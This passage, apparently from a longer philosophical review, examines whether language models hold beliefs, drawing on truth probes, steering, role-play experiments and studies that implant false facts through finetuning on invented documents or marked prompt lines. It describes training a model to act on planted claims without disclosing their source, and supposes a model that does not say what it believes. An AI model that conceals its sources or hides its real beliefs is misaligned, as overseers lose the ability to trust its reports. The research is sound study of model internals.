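The margin is positive when the probe rates the true answers as more factual overall, and negative when it rates the false answers as more factual. Telling Gemma to answer everything with its opposite because it was "opposite day" was enough to turn the margin negative. This is not good reason to conclude that Gemma had come to believe that the Earth is larger than the sun. Lampinen and colleagues therefore retrained the probe on examples with and without this instruction, so that it would pick out true answers in both cases.

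The new probe's margin reversed too, but only for some questions. In one conversation, a chatbot discussed the spiritual power of chakras and ended up calling itself a god. Gemma hadn't produced this conversation, but the researchers put it into Gemma's context as though it had. Gemma's accuracy on questions related to the conversation then fell from 77.8 per cent to zero, and the margin became negative. On general factual questions, accuracy fell only from 99 to 95 per cent and the margin stayed roughly the same. A conversation in which a chatbot discussed its own consciousness had a similar effect, as did a version that the researchers held with Gemma itself.

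Lampinen and colleagues also used a script in which two chatbots argue about whether they are conscious. The margin went back and forth with the side the model was playing. Although the earlier results, taken alone, look like a change of belief about one subject, this pattern fits role-play much better than belief, since someone reading both parts in a rehearsal wouldn't change her mind with every line.

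The margin moved far less when the user asked for a science-fiction story and the model wrote one. It hardly changed after a story about a civilisation inside the sun. An explicit story can leave the model's representation of the facts almost intact, while a role can change it even when nothing signals that a fiction has begun. So if the probe classifies "the Earth is flat" as true after a model gives in, we can't tell whether the model has changed its belief or adopted a role. If the probe still classifies the claim as false, that is some evidence against both.

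These findings come from a small number of conversations. Lampinen and colleagues read the activations after supplying an answer, so they couldn't show directly that the activations cause the model's answers. They also acknowledge that asking the question might change the role the model is playing.

### Telling the explanations apart

Since no single probe reading will do, we have to compare several observations, some from before the conversation and some from after it.

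| Test | Changed belief | Fiction or role | Changed reading | No settled state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the question before the conversation | Same answer | Same answer | Same answer | Answers vary |
| Afterwards, spell out what the question means | New answer | New answer while the role lasts | Old answer | Answers vary |
| Afterwards, end the role and set a task that depends on the claim | Uses the new claim | Uses the old claim | Uses the old claim | No consistent pattern |

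We have to test the model with reworded questions first, because context can't change a belief if the model had no steady view beforehand. Being uncertain is different from having no settled view. Someone who knows that a coin is fair gives heads a probability of 0.5 however we phrase the question. A model that gives 0.9 under one wording and 0.1 under an equivalent one also averages 0.5, but its two answers don't reflect a single opinion. I suspect that the lack of a settled view explains some of the shifts on moral dilemmas, but very few of the shifts on questions like what the capital of Spain is.

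A changed reading is easy to overlook because the words of the question stay the same. If $r$ stands for a possible reading, the probability of an answer is

$$P(\text{answer}) = \sum_r P(r)\, P(\text{answer} \mid r)$$

Context can change how a model is likely to interpret a question without changing its answer under any given interpretation. Suppose a model is asked whether it supports a ban on single-use plastics after reading a long book by an opponent of one. It might answer no with probability 0.1 if it takes the question to be about the best policy, and 0.9 if it takes it to be about the author's view. If it always interpreted the question as being about policy before reading the book, and the book makes the other interpretation 75 per cent likely, the probability of "no" rises from 0.1 to 0.7. Asking separately what the author thinks and what the best policy would be should reveal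 this. If the book changes neither answer, it has changed only how the model interprets the original question.

Telling a changed belief from a role is harder. We could tell the model that the game is over and ask again, but a model that tends to say what the user seems to want may take this as a hint to give its original answer. A practical task is better because it doesn't mention the disputed claim. After a model has agreed that the Earth is flat, the user could say that the discussion is over, give the coordinates of two islands in the southern hemisphere and ask for the shortest distance between them. If the model uses the formula for a sphere without comment, it was probably playing a role. A changed belief becomes more likely if the model uses a flat map instead and tries to explain away the flight times that don't fit.

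Even then, the role might have continued after the user tried to end it. Geng's behavioural tests face this problem because the model chooses its tools with the whole debate still in its context, and it could do so while playing a character. We could vary how clearly the role ends and see whether the model stops relying on the new claim. If the reliance persists through every change of subject and task until someone gives the model a real counterargument, calling the state a role explains no more than calling it a belief, at least for that conversation. This would still leave open whether the belief belongs to the model or only to the character.

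We can use the same tests on social associations. Telling a model to answer as a Straattaal user assigns it a role, so the resulting change in its ratings isn't evidence of an unstable belief. The dialect ratings are a better test, because models show more bias when they rate two tweets together than when they rate each separately, even though the second tweet gives no information about the first writer's education. This could happen because the model treats "how educated does this writer seem?" as a request to rank the writers when it sees both tweets. Asking it to estimate each writer's years of schooling would remove this ambiguity. If the gap between dialects still grew when the tweets appeared together, the association would be shifting for no good reason, which would count against calling it a belief.

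## Coherence and use: whether learned facts work as beliefs inside a model

If a model agrees that the Earth is flat and then calculates distances with the formula for a sphere, the new claim has had no effect beyond the argument that produced it. We can test anything a model learned in training the same way. A fact that works as a belief should fit with the other things the model takes to be true, and should affect what the model does even when nobody mentions it. With an open model, researchers can also look for an internal state that works this way.

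Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four conditions for such a state. They look inside because the usual ways of finding out what somebody believes don't work on a language model. An economist can pay a person for accurate forecasts. If you announce a probability $x$ of rain, she pays you $1-(1-x)^2$ dollars if it rains and $1-x^2$ dollars if it doesn't. When your real probability is $p$, you can expect to receive

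$$p\,[1-(1-x)^2] + (1-p)(1-x^2) = 1 - p(1-p) - (x-p)^2$$

which is largest when $x = p$, so honesty pays. A language model can't collect the money, and there is no reason to think it would want to. But researchers can read and change every one of its activations, which no economist can do with a person.

### The four conditions

The conditions apply to a pattern in the activations together with a method of reading it, such as a probe. The first condition is accuracy. The readings should mostly be right on questions where the model ought to know the answer, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. The choice of questions matters. Someone trying to understand a speaker of an unknown language would likewise start with simple topics, such as whether it is raining, before harder ones, such as monetary policy.

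A pattern can be accurate without being a belief. In an example from Levinstein and Herrmann's earlier paper, a forecaster has an uncle who is always wrong about the stock market, and she does very well by predicting the opposite of whatever he says. Her forecasts depend entirely on what he tells her, but they aren't his beliefs, because he buys shares according to his own predictions. The case fails the condition of use, which requires the model to rely on the pattern, in a role appropriate for belief, when it generates text.

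If a coherent pattern marks "Paris is in France" as true, it should mark "Paris is not in France" as false. It should mark "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" the same way. It should also cover combinations, such as "Paris is in France and Proust was a French author". A pattern that marked what is true in some fictional world could be perfectly coherent but inaccurate.

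Uniformity requires the same method of reading to work for every subject. Suppose that high values mean "true" in sentences about cities and "false" in sentences about plants. The model could track and use the truth about both subjects, but a probe trained on cities would misread every sentence about plants. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement because it makes the pattern useful to the people who study it, so failing it is weak evidence against belief. We would still say that a person has beliefs about plants if their brain stored them differently from their beliefs about cities.

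A pattern can meet each condition to varying degrees, and the more fully it meets them, the more useful it is to treat it as belief-like. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open whether stability over time should be another condition.

### Why early truth probes failed

Researchers usually train a truth probe on the activations at the end of each statement, because the activations at each word can reflect only that word and the ones before it. In "The Earth is round", only the activations at "round" can reflect whether the whole statement is true. Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell used this method in 2023 with about 6,000 statements on six subjects, including animals, cities and inventions. They trained each probe on five subjects and tested it on the sixth, and the probes did fairly well.

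Levinstein and Herrmann repeated the experiment on LLaMA 30b, an early open model from Meta, and then tested the probes on negated statements such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". The probes were right 81 to 83 per cent of the time on the original scientific facts, depending on the layer, but only 37 to 41 per cent on the negated ones, which is worse than guessing. They then trained new probes, adding the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data. Accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53 and 60 per cent.

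This looks like the insensitivity to negation that Madva finds in implicit attitudes, but it is a failure of the probes, and the model may represent truth in a way they did not detect. The probes had probably learned some feature that correlates with truth in plain statements but not in negated ones. They did not simply ignore "not", because they would then have classified each statement and its negation the same way and scored only about 18 per cent on the negated facts.

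Collin Burns and colleagues had tried to train probes without telling them which statements were true. Their method takes a statement $x^+$ and its negation $x^-$, and adjusts the probe's outputs $p$ to minimise the average of

$$\big(1 - p(x^+) - p(x^-)\big)^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The first term penalises the probe if the two probabilities don't add up to 1. The second stops it from answering 0.5 every time. When Levinstein and Herrmann tried this on their own sentences, the combined penalty was close to zero, but accuracy was only 50 to 57 per cent, and 50 is the lowest score possible with this method. At one layer, the probe tracked whether a sentence contained a negation, giving an average of 0.99 to sentences without one and 0.01 to sentences with one. A pair with exactly those values has a combined penalty of 0.0001, whichever sentence is true.

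More varied sentences can remove that mistake. A harder problem is that researchers can only label statements whose truth nobody disputes, and these also tend to be widely believed, easy to verify online and acceptable to say in public, so a probe for any of these properties would score well. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes a similar confusion between truth and the answer that the context prescribes. If the two coincide in every training example, researchers can't tell which one the probe has learned by testing it on more examples of the same kind. They need cases where the two differ. The paper also points out that a probe can fail even when the truth can still be read from the activations.

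Newer probes do better. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) describes one that correctly classifies 94 per cent of unambiguous statements, using activations from layer 12 of Llama-3-8B. In later layers the information either disappears or becomes harder to read, so a model that writes a wrong answer may have represented the right one in an earlier layer. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) compared several probes on 16 models. Those that sort statements only into true and false transferred poorly, and just one probe, which uses more than two classes, was robust, transferable and relevant to the models' outputs.

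*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) warns that even a probe that transfers well may be tracking how coherent or likely a statement is. This problem arose for its own probes with claims that people believed in a particular era, which are false but plausible. However, the direction that separated these claims from other falsehoods was nearly perpendicular to the probe's truth direction, which suggests that the model represents "people believed this" differently from "this is true".

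### What steering shows

A very accurate probe may still be in the position of the forecaster with the unreliable uncle. To find out whether the model uses what the probe reads, researchers steer the model. They push its activations $h$ along the probe's direction $w$ and let the calculation continue:

$$h' = h + \alpha \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

Steering always changes the probe's reading, because $w \cdot h'$ is larger than $w \cdot h$ by $\alpha \lVert w \rVert$. It is informative about the model only if the output changes too. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark asked a model whether statements like "Paris is in France" were true, and altered its activations to make true statements look false or false ones look true. If the model's answers get systematically worse, the steering direction contributes to those answers.

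Saying "true" or "false" is a narrow kind of use. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a more demanding test, in which it is raining and you can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The model normally recommends the umbrella. We then push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If the model now recommends the newspaper, which offers at least some protection, the representation functions as a belief, because it combines with a goal to select an action. If it recommends the apple, we may only have damaged the calculation. Researchers could check for damage by pushing equally hard in a random direction and by asking questions unrelated to umbrellas.

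Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested models on all four conditions. The "heads" are attention heads, the parts of each layer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. Accuracy was strong in the large models. Steering along the directions that probes found reliably changed the models' behavior, which supports use. Probes trained on varied data found directions that stayed consistent across subjects, which supports uniformity. Coherence was only moderate. The results were particularly encouraging for single heads. *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs* (2024) had also found that probes did consistently better on the outputs of heads than on the activations of a whole layer.

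The finding on uniformity is more favourable than earlier evidence, since Marks and Tegmark had found different directions for positive and negative sentences about cities. It reflects a fact about the model even if a probe trained on varied data is bound to find whatever the subjects have in common, because there has to be something in common to find.

Moderate coherence is harder to interpret. We would expect it from a somewhat muddled believer, but also from Levy's patchy endorsements, which enter some inferences and not others. An overall score can't distinguish between these. One model might be entirely coherent about geography and very incoherent about medicine, while another with the same score is slightly unreliable about both. To classify a particular learned association, we have to examine how the model uses it across many tasks.

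In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) object more generally that matching internal features to beliefs is too fragile a method and should be grounded in behaviour. The best evidence so far comes from a study that examined both internal features and behaviour.

### Implanting a false fact

Suppose a model knows that cakes bake at 350°F and gives sensible answers about recipes, oven settings and kitchen safety. It may have inferred these answers from the temperature, or it may have learned each one separately from text that already used the right number. When researchers train a model on a false fact, they know when the model learned it and from what.

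In *Believe It or Not: How Deeply Do LLMs Believe Implanted Facts?*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) implanted 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B, and sorted them into four grades of plausibility.

| Grade | Example | What it contradicts |
|---|---|---|
| Event after the training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 | Nothing in the training data |
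| Event before the training data ends | The golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 | Reports of the event |
| Subtle | Roman concrete heals itself by absorbing methane from the air | Technical knowledge |
| Egregious | Gravity follows an inverse-cube law | Basic science |

They compared three ways of implanting each fact. In prompting, another model wrote 20 persuasive sets of instructions, and the researchers used the most effective one. In mechanistic editing, they altered the weights directly so that a phrase like "the optimal temperature for cake baking is" leads to "450°F" instead of "350°F". In finetuning, they trained the model on a mix of 40,000 ordinary web pages and 40,000 invented documents, such as news articles, textbooks and academic papers, that took the false fact for granted.

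Slocum and colleagues call what they measured "belief depth", and divide it into generality, robustness and internal representation.

Generality is how far the model uses the fact in tasks that don't mention it. For the false claim that cakes bake at 450°F, one task was to write code for a smart oven. Another was to answer a question about safety rules in commercial bakeries, which would have to account for hotter ovens. A third was to make a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last. Prompting and finetuning did well on such tasks, except with the egregious facts. Editing did badly, often implanting one aspect of a fact and leaving the rest of the model's answers unchanged.

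This is close to the test in which a model had to work out who approves the budget after Julia's takeover. The test succeeded only when the documents were varied. When Slocum and colleagues trained models on paraphrases of a single description, the models answered direct questions about as well as those trained on varied documents, but used the fact much less in other tasks. As with Zhang's factual associations, the form of the text affected whether a model learned something it could reason with.

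In this test, however, the model could be remembering the consequence instead of inferring it. The invented documents drew on a long description of a world where the false fact holds, including some of its implications, so some of them may have discussed bakery safety. A few results are harder to explain as memory. For example, a model taught the false law of gravity also changed its estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars. A stricter test would remove every document that mentions the consequence being tested.

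### Scrutiny, pretence and the law of gravity

Slocum and colleagues tested whether the false fact held up under pressure. They told the model that it had just been finetuned on something false, and asked it to answer "according to what you actually believe, not what you were taught". They also asked it to find the errors in a text that assumed the false fact, and had another model argue against the fact over four turns. Models tended to abandon prompted and edited facts. They mostly kept finetuned facts, apart from some egregious ones, and often argued for them by citing details from the invented documents.

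Extra reasoning made almost no difference when Slocum and colleagues had Qwen3-32B, a reasoning model, think critically for up to 1,200 tokens. In one case it wrote that recipes commonly recommend 350°F, weighed the two temperatures, and still settled on 450°F.

These results help distinguish beliefs from roles. Slocum and colleagues also told a model to pretend that the false fact was true. It answered as if the fact were true when asked directly, but dropped the fact when told to scrutinise its own reasoning. The finetuned models didn't drop it, so they probably weren't just pretending.

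However, a model can hold a claim robustly without reasoning well. If it keeps defending 450°F against good arguments, it may look more like Sheryl with her flyers. Its resistance may be partly justified, since it was trained on 40,000 documents supporting the claim and only one critic is arguing against it. The results would be easier to judge if the researchers had argued just as hard against true facts that the model learned in the ordinary way.

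We can also ask whether finetuning itself treats the documents as evidence. In one respect it does. The more probable the original model found the false answer, the better the implanting worked, and this prior probability accounted for around 60 per cent of the variation between facts on most measures. Bayes' rule would also make a likelier claim easier to establish. But it made no difference whether the documents named respected institutions, invented ones or none at all, although readers who cared about evidence would want to know who was making the claim. (Replacing technical language with everyday words did weaken the effect on some tests.)

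The most revealing case involves a model finetuned on a false inverse-cube law of gravity. Under that law, doubling the distance between two bodies would cut the force between them to an eighth, when it actually falls to a quarter. The model used the false law to solve physics problems, but when Slocum and colleagues showed it a text that stated the law and asked what was wrong with the text, it could identify the law as false.

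The case is a good candidate for a patchy endorsement, because a mere association couldn't do the first part, which requires knowing how the force varies with distance, and a belief that worked normally wouldn't do the second. But the model had also learned the real law from an enormous amount of text, and finetuning may not have erased it. Perhaps physics problems bring out the new law, and requests to find errors bring out the old one. If so, the model has two competing states, each of which might behave quite consistently when active. David Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street conflicted in a similar way, and nobody concludes that he had no beliefs about it.

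To tell these apart, we could vary the critique by telling the model that a text contains exactly one error, then giving it a text with both the inverse-cube law and a wrong date for Newton's birth. If the model names only the date, a request for errors doesn't automatically bring back the real law. If it names the law every time, even when the date is wildly wrong, it still relies mostly on the old knowledge when it criticizes a text.

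### How the model represents what it was taught

Slocum and colleagues also trained an ordinary truth probe on general knowledge and applied it to the implanted facts. After either prompting or finetuning, the probe usually classified the false version as true and the original version as false, except for the most egregious facts. The prompting result is a problem for the view that such a probe reveals belief, because the prompted models dropped the same facts under scrutiny. The probe seems to register what a model is treating as true at the moment. Lampinen's role-playing conversations also suggested this.

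In a second, stricter test, the researchers finetuned a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 facts that they hadn't implanted. They trained a probe to separate truth from falsehood on 59 of the 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each subject. This procedure had a good chance of finding any single direction that could expose the implanted falsehoods. It exposed most of them, but missed all the false events from after the end of the training data and three of the five from before it. A linear probe couldn't distinguish the model's representations of these missed falsehoods from those of its genuine knowledge.

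A model may still believe a fact that the probe exposes. The probe relied partly on features connected with how normal a statement seems, and the invented documents contained more words for surprise than ordinary web pages do. A person might likewise store a surprising headline differently from the multiplication table while believing both. Other features the probe used are active for hypothetical scenarios. These are more suggestive of disbelief, because a model that represents a claim as hypothetical may not be taking it to be true.

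### False facts placed in the prompt

Ordinary prompting failed under scrutiny, but training can change how a model treats its prompt. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) finetuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on invented documents about thousands of false facts. A marked line before each document stated the fact. They then put a new fact, absent from the training data, in the same place. One example was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. They asked the model to plan a trip to Canada's capital or estimate its elevation.

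A response counted as a success if the model acted on the fact and never mentioned the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the success rate rose from 0.09 in the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. From 100 to 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about 0.1 to the success rate.

Some of this increase reflects only a change in how the model words its responses. The original model used the false fact fairly often, but almost always mentioned its source. Someone who says "according to the flyer, the market is on Sunday" and then turns up on Sunday probably believes the flyer, so mentioning a source isn't a sign of disbelief. A smaller experiment, with 40 training facts, separates the two effects. With 500 documents for each fact, the share of responses that acted on the new facts rose from 0.30 to 0.57, and the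 share that did so without mentioning the source rose from 0.08 to 0.32. So the training made the model rely more on information in the prompt and also made it less likely to mention that source.

The implanted claims held up less well under pressure than those that Sutradhar and Roger implanted by finetuning a model on one fact at a time. In one test, a user asked if the model was sure, and then said that authoritative references stated the opposite. A model that gave way here may still have believed the claim. A single line in a prompt is weak evidence that Canada's capital is in the Himalayas, and a reasonable believer might well drop that claim on hearing that authoritative references contradict it.

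Sutradhar and Roger also looked inside the model, using a technique that estimates which words its intermediate activations point towards. They counted words like "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". In the original model, these were much more common when the prompt contained a false fact, but in the finetuned model they were no more common for a false fact than for a true one. This suggests that the finetuned model wasn't silently rejecting what it wrote, although it may lack the skill to notice the conflict. They expect that more capable models could be harder to convince, because such models have firmer prior knowledge and are better at noticing claims that conflict with it.

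They also tried rewarding the model for not mentioning the prompt. The success rate rose further, but they acknowledge that the model may have learned to stay silent about the prompt rather than to hold the belief.

In this experiment, the weights acquired a readiness to adopt whatever claim the marked line contains, not a belief about Canada. Sutradhar and Roger chose training settings that left the model's answers about the training facts unchanged when the marked line was missing. If there is a belief about New York, it lasts only as long as the context that contains the line.

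### Belief, or something that functions like it

By these measures, plausible false facts that a model learned from many varied documents come closest to working as beliefs. The model uses them in distant tasks, maintains them under scrutiny and represents the most plausible ones like the rest of its knowledge. Much of its ordinary factual knowledge presumably works at least as well. A fact implanted by ordinary prompting behaves more like a supposition, which the model uses for a task but drops when someone asks what is really true. An edited fact behaves most like an association, because the edit links one phrase to another and changes little else. This may be partly due to the editing method, which its developers designed for single sentences and Slocum and colleagues used for whole stories.

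The pairing of Ben with the office is still unclassified. A truth probe tests statements, and the pairing isn't one. Even if a probe showed that the model represents "Men make better managers than women" as false, the pairing might still raise the probability of "Ben" without involving that claim. The behavioural tests are more promising. If GPT-4 believed the claim, it should also predict lower profits or more resignations at a company because a woman runs it, without being asked to compare her with a man. Slocum and colleagues caution that they studied isolated facts, and that larger systems of belief, or beliefs about what is good or right, may work differently.

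Passing all these tests would show only what a state does. Herrmann and Levinstein choose their conditions partly so that calling a representation a belief will be useful to researchers, and they deliberately write "belief-like". They set aside whether a model's words refer to anything and whether it means to communicate, although doubts about both are among the sceptics' main reasons for denying that language models have beliefs. Sutradhar and Roger also state that when they say a model "believes" a fact, they mean that it behaves as if it does. A model that sets every oven to 450°F, plans the bakery's budget around that temperature and defends the figure against a critic has a state with much of the functional role of a belief. Whether that is enough to make the state a belief depends on what belief is.

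## What the main accounts of belief say about language models

Philosophers who disagree about what belief is still agree on most ordinary cases. If you say the market is on Sunday, plan your weekend around it and are surprised to find the hall empty, almost all of them will say that you believed it. A language model can say that the market is on Sunday and perhaps plan around it, but it may feel no surprise and want nothing from the market. How much these differences matter depends on which features of the ordinary case make it one of belief.

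### Belief as a pattern of dispositions

In 1949 Gilbert Ryle described what it is to believe that the ice is dangerously thin. You tell people it's thin, object when they deny it and draw conclusions from it. You also skate warily, shudder, imagine accidents and warn other skaters. According to dispositionalists, to have the belief is to be disposed to do things like these.

Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots “Believe”*, defends a version that includes conscious experiences and inferences as well as outward behaviour. He compares beliefs to personality traits. An extravert's brain explains why she seeks company, but she would be just as extraverted if something different in her head produced the same tendencies. In his example, your friend Trina believes that plaid dungarees are hideous. Your friend Jordan would say, feel and infer all the same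 things but has a different internal structure, so a stricter philosopher says Jordan only "schmelieves" it. Schwitzgebel replies that we would then need a third word for what Trina and Jordan share, and that we would use it most of the time, because we usually want to know how our friends will react to something like a birthday present, not how their minds are built.

People sometimes lack part of the pattern. A skater who says nothing because he would enjoy seeing the others fall in still believes the ice is thin, and his malice excuses the missing warning. When there is no such excuse, Schwitzgebel thinks we should often refuse to give a yes or no answer about whether the person has the belief. He compares this to describing his computer, which is stable except when it has recently run a print job. He could call it stable if his son wanted to play games on a plane, and unstable if a friend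 wanted to print her dissertation, but the most accurate answer describes when it is likely to crash.

Schwitzgebel also places Juliet, who sincerely professes racial equality but reacts in ways that conflict with it, in between believing and not believing. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* lists the verdicts of other philosophers, who variously hold that she believes in equality, that she believes the opposite, that she believes both, and that she switches between them. He also separates belief from judgement, the passing event of affirming something. A driver reads that his usual bridge has closed and immediately judges that he needs another route, but the next morning he heads for the bridge as usual. His judgement was sincere, but his wider dispositions hadn't changed to match it. So even if GPT-4's denial of a stereotype is a sincere judgement, this wouldn't be enough to show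 that it believes in equality.

Conscious experience is a large part of the pattern for Schwitzgebel, and he thinks that something with no experiences at all could at best be an in-between case. Because he expects people to argue for a long time about whether AI systems are conscious, he introduces belief\*, pronounced "belief-star", which leaves the conscious part out. A language model has the belief\* that P if:

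- it consistently outputs P, or something equivalent, when someone asks about P directly;
- it frequently does so when P is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely outputs the negation of P, or claims not to know, and it treats what plainly follows from P the same way;
- when P and its other beliefs\* clearly imply Q, and Q matters to what it is about to write, it commonly outputs Q or becomes more likely to do so later;
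- these tendencies are fairly stable unless new evidence against P appears.

By this standard, Schwitzgebel thinks ChatGPT probably has the belief\* that Paris is the capital of France. He denies that GPT-4.5 had a belief\* about whether waffles are better than eggs, since its preference changed from one occasion to another. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, then counted along the row and concluded that it was cobalt, which is correct. Newer models may well answer the manganese question consistently. The waffle example is more lasting because the question has no correct answer that models could learn from further training.

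A model with uneven associations can therefore have some beliefs\* and lack others, with many cases in between. Schwitzgebel says an attribution only has to be good enough for the purpose at hand, and he doesn't look for a sharp border. Critics call this approach unscientific because it ignores the mechanisms that produce the behaviour. He answers that a theory built around human mechanisms would rule out aliens and machines as believers before anyone had examined them.

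It is harder to decide what counts as an excuse. GPT-4 doesn't assert that men make better managers. Post-training may have hidden a belief, much as malice keeps the skater quiet, or removed part of the pattern that makes up the belief. Schwitzgebel's rough rule is to reject an excuse if accepting it would make the attribution useless for prediction, but this depends on what we want to predict. Someone who wants to know how GPT-4 will answer a direct question should count the denial against the belief, while an employer who uses it to screen applications cares more about whom it picks.

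### Belief as an inner representation

Representationalists think a belief is an inner state with the right content and the right role. To believe that Paris is in France, you need an inner state that represents Paris as being in France. Most representationalists are also functionalists, who define a state's role by its causes and effects. A belief's causes include perception, testimony and inference, and its effects include assertions, further conclusions and actions.

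In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) first ask whether language models represent the world at all. They collect five conditions from different theories of representation. A model's internal states should carry information about the world, affect its behaviour, support familiar kinds of reasoning, and have a structure that mirrors what they represent. They should also have come about through something like natural selection, which could include training. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that there is good evidence that language models meet all five conditions.

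Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that researchers trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or showing it a board. Using probes, researchers could read from its activations whether each of the 64 squares was black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. When they changed the activations to flip a square, the model's next move was legal on the altered board. The model also played equally well in games that began with an opening move missing from its training data, which is hard to explain by memorisation.

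Yet Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, point to later work in which Othello-GPT seems to work out the board using many local and sometimes conflicting rules rather than a single consistent method. So a model can have real representations and still use them unevenly. Finding a representation that carries the right information doesn't show that it works as a belief throughout the model.

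Goldstein and Levinstein's second question is whether models are disposed to act. Nearly every theory connects belief with desire, so a system that represented a great deal but pursued nothing might have no beliefs. They reject the objection that a language model can't act because it only produces text, arguing that a person who lived entirely through text could obviously have beliefs and desires, and that some models control robot arms. They also discuss coding agents, which split a large task into parts, write the code, run tests and change the plan when something fails. We would naturally say that such an agent wants to fix the program and believes that the fault is in a particular file.

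They give three reasons for caution. The user sets the agent's goals, a session often starts with no memory of earlier ones, and an agent's behaviour may come from a patchwork of training and instructions with no clear order of priority. The first reason seems the weakest, since employees also get many of their goals from other people. But an employee usually has some desire of her own, such as wanting to be paid, that makes her take on the employer's goal. It isn't clear what the equivalent would be for a model.

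Goldstein and Levinstein think instability is potentially the most serious threat, because a slight change of wording can make a model behave very differently. They suggest two replies. Perhaps each conversation involves a different agent with its own interests, so one may want to play chess and another to write poetry. Or perhaps the model always has the same underlying goal, such as pleasing the user, and its answers vary because it doesn't always say what it believes. The second reply needs independent support, since otherwise we could explain away any contradiction as a lie. It would get some support if a probe that passed the tests for truth gave the same reading while the answers changed.

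They conclude that the evidence on action isn't decisive, but that representationalists are in a better position than people who rely on behaviour alone, because researchers can inspect everything inside an open model. What researchers find there may still not settle the question. *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs* points out that a state can fill only part of a functional role. The metaphor of a "belief box", which philosophers sometimes use, hides this possibility because a sentence is either in a box or not. Slocum and colleagues taught a model a false law of gravity, which it used in some tasks and rejected in others. Even if researchers found one state behind both responses, they would have to decide how much of the role a state must fill to count as a belief.

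### Belief as what makes behaviour predictable

Interpretivists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that to have beliefs and desires is to behave in a way that explanations citing beliefs and desires predict well. On their view, inner states matter only because they produce the behaviour. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) compares two explanations of why somebody buys a cup of coffee. One describes her cells in enormous detail, and the other cites her desire for coffee and her belief that buying it is the best way to get some. The first is far more complex, and any gain in accuracy is too small to justify that.

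In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) turned this into an experiment. They inferred a model's degree of belief, as a single number, from some of its answers and tested whether that number predicted its other answers. They used 500 cases in each of three areas. In the first, the model read a patient's details and judged whether the patient had chronic kidney disease. In the second, it read the transcript of a game of Werewolf, in which players try to identify the secret werewolf among them, and judged whether a particular player was the werewolf. In the third, it predicted which of two conditions in a social science experiment would give the higher result.

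For each case, the model responded to 16 different prompts. Three asked how likely the event was, as a number, a range or a point on a scale. One asked for a plain decision, such as whether to vote a player out. The other twelve asked for decisions under specified conditions. Some of these were bets that won $r$ points if the event occurred and lost one point if it didn't. If your degree of belief in the event is $z$, the bet's expected gain is

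$$zr - (1-z)$$

which is positive when $z > 1/(r+1)$. Smolin and Wilder set $r$ to 2, 4, 9 and 19, so the bet is worth taking above 33.3, 20, 10 and 5 per cent. They then presented the same four choices in two other ways. In one, the prompt stated the threshold directly. In the other, it said that missing a real case was $r$ times as costly as a false alarm. A model with a degree of belief of 0.15 should therefore decline at the first two thresholds and act at the last two, whichever way the prompt puts it. One number fixes all twelve decisions.

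Real answers are noisier than this, so the researchers modelled the probability of acting on prompt $j$ as

$$\log\frac{P(\text{act})}{1-P(\text{act})} = \alpha_j + \beta_j \log\frac{z}{1-z}, \qquad \beta_j > 0$$

Requiring $\beta_j$ to be positive means that a stronger belief can only make the action more likely. Without restrictions like this, the result would mean little, because a single number can encode almost any behaviour if the formula for decoding it is complicated enough.

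They fitted the formula on some cases and tested it on others. In one test they inferred $z$ from the three probability answers and predicted the thirteen decisions, and in another they did the reverse. They scored the predictions by how often these ranked cases correctly, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Predictions for highly capable models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and those for weaker models scored much lower. In a stricter test, they left a way of presenting the choice, or a whole area, out of the fitting and then predicted decisions in it. Predictions for the most capable models stayed accurate, while those for weaker models got much worse.

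Weaker models also often needed a higher degree of belief to act when the prompt described the action as a bet, even though the payoffs were equivalent. This effect was largely absent in the strongest model, GPT-5.6 Terra. For the best models, asking for a probability gave over 90 per cent of the full method's predictive performance. So a capable model's stated confidence is usually a good guide to its decisions, at least on questions like these.

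In another experiment, Smolin and Wilder had two models write several pieces of reasoning about the same case, then asked for a probability several times after each piece. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. Two runs of one model can therefore reach noticeably different degrees of belief from the same information, which makes it harder to say what "the model" believes.

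These results make a good case that the concept of belief is useful for predicting what capable models do. They are less informative about learned associations, because each belief concerned a new patient or player the model had just read about. The prompts also supplied the goals by stating the payoffs, so the experiment doesn't test whether models have desires of their own. Smolin and Wilder acknowledge that a sceptic could accept every result and still deny that models believe anything.

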